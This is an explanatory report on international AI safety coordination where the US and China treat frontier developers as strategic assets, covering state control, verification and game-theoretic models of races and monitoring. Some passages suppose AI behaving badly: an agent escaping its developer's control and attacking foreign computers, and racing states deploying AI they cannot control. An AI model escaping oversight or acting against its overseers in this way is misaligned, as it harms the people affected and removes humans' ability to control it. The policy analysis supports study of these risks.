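# International coordination on AI safety when leading developers are national strategic assets

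## How AI developers become strategic assets, and what states could agree on

International coordination on AI safety is governments' attempt to agree on how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI: which tests a system should pass, which uses to forbid, how to warn each other when something goes wrong, and whether to slow development. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are among their Chinese competitors. These frontier developers are businesses with investors and customers, and they mostly sell software for everyday work.

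Governments have begun to treat AI developers as strategic assets, meaning companies or technologies that a state protects, directs or withholds because its national power depends on them. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that China, like the United States, now regarded such AI as a critical national asset. Any agreement on AI safety therefore has to cover companies that the participating states regard as strategic assets.

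AI developers become strategic assets largely because of what their models can do. A model that quickly finds software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. For this reason, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release in 2026 and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review's essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a developer that restricts a model in this way has already conceded the main premise of government control, which is that some capabilities matter too much to release like ordinary products.

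Nuclear technology offers a precedent because it is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares it with AI and concludes that states end up asserting control over strategic applications, without owning the underlying physics or mathematics. The comparison has limits, since the US government ran the nuclear programme from the start, whereas private companies developed frontier AI. A model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the working model, can also spread around the world within hours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the nuclear analogy because the same chips serve video games, logistics and medical imaging. Nvidia has a commercial interest in exporting chips, but The Cairo Review takes his objection seriously because governments have a reason to control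 AI as a weapon if company leaders describe it as one.

### Degrees of state involvement

Nationalisation, the transfer of a company into state ownership, is the most extreme form of state control. The Cairo Review describes three stages that come before it.

*Visibility* means that the government knows what developers are building. It asks for reports on large training runs and data centres, tests models before release, and receives notice of incidents. It also needs to know about models that the public never sees. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, predicts that governments will want information about such systems, especially if developers stop releasing their best models. It suggests obtaining this information through partnerships or licences.

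Under *conditional permission*, the government has a say in who may use a model and when. It may restrict a model to vetted users, delay its release, or forbid the company from publishing its weights.

*Operational integration* makes the developer part of the state's own operations. The company builds some models in classified facilities, its engineers work alongside intelligence staff, and public agencies get priority access to its capacity in a crisis.

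*Ownership* can be partial, as with the 10% stake the US government took in the chipmaker Intel, or complete. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area) into one project under its direct control. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a national project might also be a public-private partnership or a government-led coalition.

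Governments do not have to go through these stages in order. American agencies were using Anthropic's models in classified environments before anyone had settled who in the US government could decide whether a model was safe to release. A state can therefore depend heavily on a developer while having little formal authority over it.

### The American pattern: contracts, tests and export law

The United States leaves its AI developers privately owned but constrains them in several ways. Contracts set the terms on which public agencies use their models. Developers can try to write limits into those terms. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was over such limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

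The US government first required AI developers to report their safety tests and now relies on voluntary testing. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to direct industry for national defence. Companies had to notify the government of plans to train any model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and disclose the results of their safety tests. The order never required any particular test, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Leading developers have since agreed to voluntary evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the government-run AI security institutes that test frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day period in which the government can examine certain models before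 release. The order rejects licensing, but The Cairo Review cites reports that executives at several companies now believe the government expects them to provide early access.

Export controls, legal restrictions on giving foreign persons or countries access to a technology, are the least voluntary of the three. The United States first applied them to compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and late in 2026 announced a licence requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In June 2026 it applied export control law to models, with a directive barring foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's two most capable systems.

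These powers can also keep the companies from leaving the US. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would let a president stop a developer from moving its funds, equipment and model weights abroad. The president could use either without the vote in Congress that expropriation or nationalisation would require.

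### China's steering of private developers

China's leading developers are also mostly private, but the state influences them through more channels. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering".

Filing rules are the most visible instrument. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 19, providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. By 28 February 2026, providers had completed filings for 796 services and registered a further 481 applications or functions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative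 AI service information*. However, Article 2 exempts organisations that research, develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. The rules therefore don't cover a powerful model that a company keeps for internal use, which might well be the kind that worries a safety regulator most.

The Chinese state also influences AI developers through access to computing power. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from an American foreign-policy institute, describes provincial and municipal governments that hand out vouchers for computing time and subsidies for models. Nationally, the current five-year plan continues work on a National Unified Computing Power Network, meant to pool computing resources across the country. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan, sees this as a response to American chip controls, because China has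 fewer advanced chips available and has to get more out of the hardware it has. Planning also directs demand. Kong and Li's *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (2026) describes the "AI+ Initiative" as an effort to embed AI in every sector of the economy, which gives companies that follow the plan a large domestic market.

In October 2026 Beijing added a proposal for export controls of its own. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that it leaves out access through application programming interfaces, the connections by which a customer uses a model that stays on the developer's computers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

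- training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters (its individual weights);
- it ranks among the global top ten in public evaluations, on measures that include performance, usage and safety.

ChinaTalk found that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but four had crossed the second. The third is vague enough to cover many more. The controls exempt technology already in the public domain, but companies have had to register any export of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

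ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the filing registry, found that private companies drive AI development in China and that local governments compete to attract them, so it would be a mistake to infer from the evidence above that Chinese developers carry out a central plan. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work, in contrast to their American rivals. That claim deserves some caution because China publishes little about its military procurement.

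Neither government needs formal nationalisation to get most of what it wants. A contributor to *Soft Nationalization*, a forecast of American policy, distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it and said the American state is probably interested in only some kinds of control. In the United States, a takeover would also raise constitutional, antitrust and compensation questions that courts could take years to resolve. Chinese officials face fewer legal obstacles, but a seized company might lose its best engineers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The Cairo Review expects outright seizure only after a shock, such as a major military crisis or a catastrophic cyber or biological incident.

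### Four objects of agreement

Proposals for coordination are easier to compare once it is clear what the states would be agreeing about.

Technical standards are shared definitions and testing methods, such as a common figure for the amount of computing power at which a training run deserves attention. Some convergence has happened without negotiation. China's draft uses the same 10²⁶ figure that Biden's order used in 2023 and a California law uses now, and China's commerce ministry said that it had consulted international practice.

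A red line is a use or capability of AI that the parties agree never to permit. The clearest example is letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. States that never meant to cross a red line give up little by agreeing to it, so red lines are easier to accept than most other proposals.

Incident handling covers what governments do after something has gone wrong. They might set up an incident channel, a fixed line of communication for warning each other about serious AI incidents. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked computers abroad, the developer's government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack.

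Limits on development restrict what developers may build, for example by capping the computing power of any single training run or temporarily halting training above a certain level. Such limits directly affect national advantage. They also create the risk of breakout, a secret or sudden departure from an agreement to gain a decisive lead.

An essay in the Cairo Review recommends a narrow agenda for Washington and Beijing of shared evaluation of dangerous capabilities, notice before risky releases, protection of model weights, incident reporting and a few red lines. The agenda includes no limits on development, yet the essay ends by calling for an agreement with China on guardrails for development before AI systems can improve themselves without human help. The author evidently considers the modest items achievable but doubts they will be enough.

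### Three strengths of commitment

The same promise can also be weak or strong, depending on what the other parties can check.

A *trust-based agreement* is a commitment with no agreed way to check compliance. For example, two presidents might declare that humans will always control nuclear launch decisions, even though neither can inspect the other's command system to confirm it. The declaration may still have value, for instance by giving officials on each side a reason to object to projects that conflict with it.

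A *confidence-building measure* is a limited step that lowers the risk of states misreading each other's actions, without restricting capabilities. For example, one government might tell another that a domestic company is about to release a model with strong cyber capabilities. The release still goes ahead, but the other government has time to prepare its defences and less reason to mistake the release for a hostile act.

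A *verified agreement* lets each party check, by agreed means, whether the others are complying. For example, two states that capped the size of training runs could let inspectors count the chips in both countries' largest data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government-run AGI project should include a team to develop such methods, including controls that manufacturers would build into chips.

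An ambitious agreement can be weaker than a modest one if it has no means of checking compliance. A ceiling on training may rely entirely on trust, for example, while a modest standard for reporting incidents could include inspections. Announcements tend to emphasise what an agreement covers, so readers who want to judge how much a commitment is worth need to look at how compliance will be checked.

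### What state ties make harder

Close ties between developers and governments create some problems that coordination among independent companies would not have.

*A safety test may reveal military capability.* Testers assess whether a model is dangerous in cyber operations by measuring how well it finds and exploits unknown flaws. The result also indicates how useful the model would be to an attacker. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If so, Beijing would learn something about an American intelligence tool from a full test report. Secrecy already affects domestic testing, since under the June 2026 order the government uses a classified threshold to determine which models it previews. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence institute, contrasts this with the European Union's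 AI Act, which gives regulators access to models on a published legal basis. Rival states could probably share test methods more easily than results, but neither side would learn from the methods alone what the other had built.

*A safety rule may serve to exclude a rival.* China's commerce ministry said its draft AI export controls aim to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and advance international governance, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The draft does cover tools that write and modify malicious code. But it belongs to a package that also restricts solar and biomedical technologies, and a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* observed that China has a growing edge in these industries. American arguments also mix safety with competition.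 Anthropic has argued both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. As a result, an American safety standard can look like containment to Chinese officials.

Motives of this kind are hard to prove, so it is more practical to ask whether a foreign developer that met every safety condition would gain access under the rule. If the rule would still exclude the developer because of its nationality, it serves some purpose besides safety.

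*A government may override a company's promise.* Developers make commitments to foreign customers and governments about access, testing and continuity of service. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic suspended the two models for all customers because it could not verify nationality in real time. RUSI concludes that companies in this position can hardly be consistent in their commitments to others, particularly Europeans. Moving abroad does not free Chinese companies from their government's control either. Beijing ordered Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, to be undone, even though Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it.

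State control of developers could arguably also help international coordination, because a state that controls its developers can make them comply with an agreement. A government without that control could sign a limit on training that its companies then ignore. Control through licences, inspections or chip supply would make its commitment more credible. It could also reduce the number of projects to supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies supply the newest chips first to a joint public-private partnership, which might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one without banning private developers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised project have fixed risk thresholds at which work must stop, and a board with legal authority to refuse the training of new models.

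The argument holds only to the extent that the state controls the activity an agreement covers. Washington's most forceful measures so far concern exports and foreign users, and it is disputed whether the Defense Production Act would let a president stop private training runs. China's filing rules apply once a service opens to the public. Chinese officials could intervene earlier by instructing developers directly, but a foreign government would have trouble confirming that they had. A state that ran development itself would have enough control, but it would also have the most to gain from breakout, since, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, such a project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries.

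## Formal models of when rivals keep an agreement

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a state would keep an AI agreement purely out of self-interest. In most of the models in this section, two states each choose whether to hold back or race. The conclusions depend heavily on the value the modeller assigns to each outcome, and nobody has measured those values.

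### Two readings of an AI race

Arguments against restraint often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view in *Against racing to AGI*, but set it out with the payoffs in the middle column below. The right-hand column changes one number to produce a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

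| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that races. Both therefore race and get 2, though both would get 3 if they held back. Only the order of these numbers matters. In the stag hunt, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, for instance because a hurried developer might lose control of its system, so each state does what it expects its rival to do.

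*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that harms both countries, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The paper justifies this omission by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one.

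Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and point out that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does. The two games might also describe different parts of the same rivalry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI systems, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

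Two countries racing each other could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because mutual racing is stable in both. The games differ in what a government would do if it were confident that its rival had stopped. It would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but stop too in a stag hunt. Internal government assessments of the danger would help show which game applies, as would any case in which a government slowed its own programme after credible news of a rival's delay. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a government that planned to race alone would also have reason to say it was willing to stop.

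Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to identify the conditions that produce each game. Their states are competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. A state that pauses adds no risk of catastrophe of its own. A state that races accepts a 15% risk, and a catastrophe would harm both countries. Four variables determine the result: the capability gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the system, and uncertainty over whether anyone can build it. Different values lead to four "worlds":

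- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat.
- In *Preemption*, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In *Trust*, both prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop, as in the stag hunt.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

In a simplified calculation, whether a state prefers to race or pause depends on how bad losing control would be. Let a safe win be worth 1 and losing control be worth −C. Suppose that a state racing alone is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of losing control, that a joint pause gives each state an even chance of a safe win later, and that the loser gets nothing. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C and the joint pause is worth 0.5, so the state prefers the pause only if losing control would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win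 would be good. If the loser kept 30% of the winner's benefit, the threshold would fall to about 1.3. A smaller winner's advantage also leaves more room for a pause in Roussel and colleagues' fuller model.

They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This evidence is about researchers and the public, but the model depends on the perceptions of the officials who would decide. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

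### Why slow detection destroys agreements

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states may hold back if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose that they agree on restraint, and that if one discovers the other cheating, both race from then on. The following quantities matter:

- T is what a state gains per period by racing while the other holds back.
- R is what each gains per period when both hold back.
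- P is what each gains per period when both race.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period.
- k is the number of periods before the other state discovers the cheating.

The condition for restraint then takes three steps to derive.

1. A state that always complies receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) today.
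2. A state that cheats receives T for k periods and P in every later period, which is worth T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d).
3. Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP. Rearranging gives **dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other state discovers cheating after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes four periods, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore comply if it expected discovery after three periods, because 0.8³ is about 0.51, but not after four, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. One more period of undetected cheating is enough to end the agreement, even if neither side's aims change.

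The discount factor reflects the chance that the contest will end for good as well as a government's patience, because later punishment counts for less if the contest may end first. In this example, a government with a discount factor of 0.95 would tolerate a delay of 13 periods. A 15% chance in each period that the contest ends lowers the effective factor to about 0.81, which allows a delay of only three periods.

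Negotiators can also change the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, examines which kind of agreement would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. In the notation above, such an agreement has a low T. The study adds that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a defector then gives up more safety by leaving.

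### A race in which caution costs speed

In the repeated game, the contest can go on indefinitely, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first transformative AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

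A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lower safety also adds a risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss at **s = μ/(en)**, or teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

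Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
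| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, information about capabilities raises it too. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team can take only the precautions that still keep it ahead, so it cuts precautions when the race is close.

The teams in the model have no agreement and only race, so they use information about a rival solely to decide how much safety to give up. States with an agreement need information to find out whether the other side is cheating, so this result doesn't show that inspections are dangerous.

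### Monitoring that reveals too much

Inspections meant to catch cheating can also reveal military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm secretly, and the other can respond by building up its own weapons or attacking. The first state can either open itself to monitoring or stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites.

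A workable agreement has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* sets a minimum level of monitoring, at which detection is just likely enough to deter cheating. This minimum is higher if the monitored state could arm quickly or would gain much from arming. The *security requirement* sets a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

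Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Monitoring could then be perfect, so the rival would notice any cheating at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement. Until then, both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This suggests that a strong temptation to cheat prevents an agreement only when it requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely accept. The main model lets only one side arm, but an online appendix shows that the main results hold when both can.

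How severe the trade-off is depends on which activity is restricted and who runs the sites. Plants that produce fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, are large and few, so inspectors can check them without looking at much else. Turning the material into weapons, however, takes little space and could happen at many military bases, so checking for it would expose far more. Civilian firms in an open society usually keep few military secrets at the places inspectors want to visit, whereas a facility run by the armed forces may be full of them.

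AI is difficult on the first count because it is dual-use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma this creates for states, which may want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. On the second count, AI's position depends on how far governments draw developers into secret work. A commercial data centre might resemble the civilian site in Coe and Vaynman's comparison, but one that also served an intelligence agency would resemble the military site.

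### The agreement clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines a model of technical progress with a game in which monitoring costs money. It takes much of its scenario from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause frontier development for five years. Its central question is how much time one country has to respond if the other secretly resumes development during a pause.

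*The response window.* In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their models. The follower normally advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the follower cheats, diffusion slows as it approaches the stationary leader, so catching up takes longer than six months. With constant research speed a, initial gap G and a share δ of the remaining gap closed by diffusion each month, catching up takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. Gan chooses inputs so that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress and catching up takes 12 months. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart.

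In Gan's model, installed compute doubles every six months, even while both countries comply. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute and closes the same gap faster. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's known models have improved.

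Gan assigns a value of 1 to national survival and 4 to strategic control, which the countries would share equally in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. In the repeated game's notation, joint restraint is worth R = (1 − 0.1)(1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Undetected cheating gives T = 3.2, an open race gives P = 1.0, and waiting while the other country advances gives 0.6.

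If monitoring produces m findings per month, the probability of catching a secret programme within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught cheating gets P = 1.0 instead of T = 3.2, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught within the window reaches (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This is the same ratio as in the repeated game, with the probability of timely detection replacing the discount factor. To reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383.

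Joint restraint raises each country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so each will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the amount of monitoring, so m can be at most 0.0556.

The critical window is about 6.9 months (0.383 divided by 0.0556). If the window is shorter, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and neither country would then willingly pay for enough monitoring. The main example fixes the window for detecting cheating by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would make the leader's cheating decisive, the agreement stops working after 12.4 months.

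When two countries start level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so Gan instead asks how large a lead a breakout must open before it becomes decisive. Gan measures this lead as Δ, the number of months the same progress would take at full speed from the start of the scenario. After d months of pause (d no longer denotes the discount factor), the time to respond is (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)], where γ is the growth rate of research capacity. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the time to respond is 12 months at the start of the pause and 7.0 months a year later. It falls to the critical 6.9 months soon afterwards.

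The table shows the last month in which each version of the agreement still works.

| Situation | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| Leader and follower, main example | 18.9 |
| Same, monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Same, monitoring at double the cost | Never works |
| Same, two months needed to restart | 10.9 |
| Same, compute doubling every three months | 10.9 |
| Same, with the follower matching the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
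| Follower six months behind, with the leader's compute and no diffusion | Never works |
| Equals, 6-month lead decisive | Never works |
| Equals, 9-month lead decisive | 5.7 |
| Equals, 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
| Equals, 18-month lead decisive | 22.8 |

An agreement between near equals is therefore harder to maintain, unless a breakout has to make a lot of progress before it matters. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. But if monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with that follower could at least begin.

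Deterrence in Gan's sense also leaves a great deal of danger, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. That level deters only a government that calculates as the model assumes. Even a 50% chance of catching a breakout at the start of the pause would cost each country about 1.56, slightly more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need much cheaper monitoring or would have to value restraint far more.

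### What changes when developers are strategic assets

None of these models has a variable for state control of companies, but state control would plausibly alter several of their inputs.

The value of winning would probably rise. If Gan's figure for strategic control goes from 4 to 6 with everything else unchanged, joint restraint and cheating both become more valuable, but the value of cheating rises more. The critical window lengthens from 6.9 to 8.6 months, and the agreement stops working after about 12 months instead of 18.9.

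Monitoring would cost more if developers worked in classified facilities. In Gan's example, an increase of about 74% in its cost would prevent an agreement from starting. His figure covers only the resources spent on monitoring, as he acknowledges, and leaves out the loss of security that concerns Coe and Vaynman. If a country could safely accept no more than 0.04 findings per month, the agreement would need a window of 9.6 months and would fail between the sixth and the twelfth month, even if both governments could afford more inspections.

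Other effects of state control could favour an agreement. Stronger protection of model weights and research would slow diffusion. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and export controls that halved the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it to 13.3 months. These gains could disappear if the follower built up its own research in response, because research, unlike diffusion, doesn't fade as the gap closes. A government that could order its developers to resume work at once would also avoid the delays that shorten the agreement in the table.

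State control might also reduce the number of competing projects, as under the joint partnership described earlier. In the race model, when teams don't know their capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so four companies with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as dangerous as two national projects with an enmity of 1. Mergers at home therefore make the race safer only if hostility between the remaining projects rises by a smaller factor than the number of projects falls.

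### Testing the assumptions

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a government may sign an agreement that a company, a ministry or the next government breaks. Gan acknowledges that he doesn't model developers and governments making decisions together. In the repeated game, the prospect of a new government would seem to reduce trust by making future rewards less certain.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political change can have the opposite effect. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. States convinced that their adversary will cheat sign nothing. When domestic upheaval makes them less sure, they may find cooperation worth the risk if the agreement includes extensive monitoring. States that already cooperate informally may respond to similar doubts by putting their arrangement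 in writing and agreeing to exchange some information. On this view, uncertainty about Chinese or American politics would make strong verification more important, but wouldn't necessarily be a reason to postpone talks.

*The payoffs are known.* Gan states that no evidence guides his values for survival and strategic control, so the months in his results aren't forecasts. The results also depend on how dangerous racing is. His main game is based on a scenario in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, but it uses milder risks. With the scenario's own figures, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat credible. In a less dangerous scenario, where full-speed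 development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement fails almost immediately because the benefit of restraint is too small to justify the monitoring.

The two governments could also disagree about the danger. If the leader feared losing control and the follower didn't, they would be in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, where one country can exploit the other's pause. A joint assessment of the risks might then help an agreement more than another inspection would.

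*A breakout gives a decisive lead.* In the main example, Gan counts the agreement as lost once a cheating follower passes the leader's frozen models, which he notes is an assumption about the value of a lead. Even if the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, doing so in month 39.6. If only being first to that level mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage.

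### Whether a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls this belief, which makes racing attractive, the "Regulation Sacrifice". He doesn't deny that countries compete over AI or that it raises security problems.

According to Abiri, this belief rests on three false promises. The first is a durable lead. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, so a country that gives up oversight for speed gains an advantage of only months. The second is faster innovation, which he disputes by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He notes that much of the research on this point concerns environmental regulation, and it may not transfer to limits on training frontier models. The third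 is greater security. Abiri expects deregulation to help adversaries wage information warfare in the near term, to spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually to lead countries to deploy AI systems they can't control.

Those who favour racing reply that a short lead could be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". One argument for this view, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and then criticise, is that AI systems may start to speed up AI research, with each advance making the next one faster. A lead of a few months could then become a very large gap in capability. In Gan's scenario, for example, development at full speed takes 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three of those months.

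Abiri's figures can't settle this dispute because they compare systems' performance during a period of gradual progress and don't show what would happen if AI research began to accelerate itself. They also can't cover unreleased models. But advocates of racing rely on a forecast, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others even if the technical part of that forecast came true.

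An agreement is easier to sustain if leads are short-lived, because the temptation to cheat is smaller. Lowering T from 5 to 4 in the repeated game reduces the discount factor needed with a four-period delay from 0.84 to 0.76. But if a secret programme can win outright before anyone discovers it, the other country cannot punish the cheating, and no discount factor makes restraint worthwhile.

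## What earlier agreements between rivals show

The formal models include the possibility of a hidden breakout, and one has already happened under a treaty that banned biological weapons. That treaty and five other agreements differ in how far each side could verify the other's compliance, from no checks to inspectors counting warheads.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Under Article I, members may never "develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes or toxins for hostile purposes. The negotiators set up no formal way to check compliance. Non-aligned states had asked for strict verification, but Cold War tensions led the negotiators to postpone the question, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). A member that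 suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

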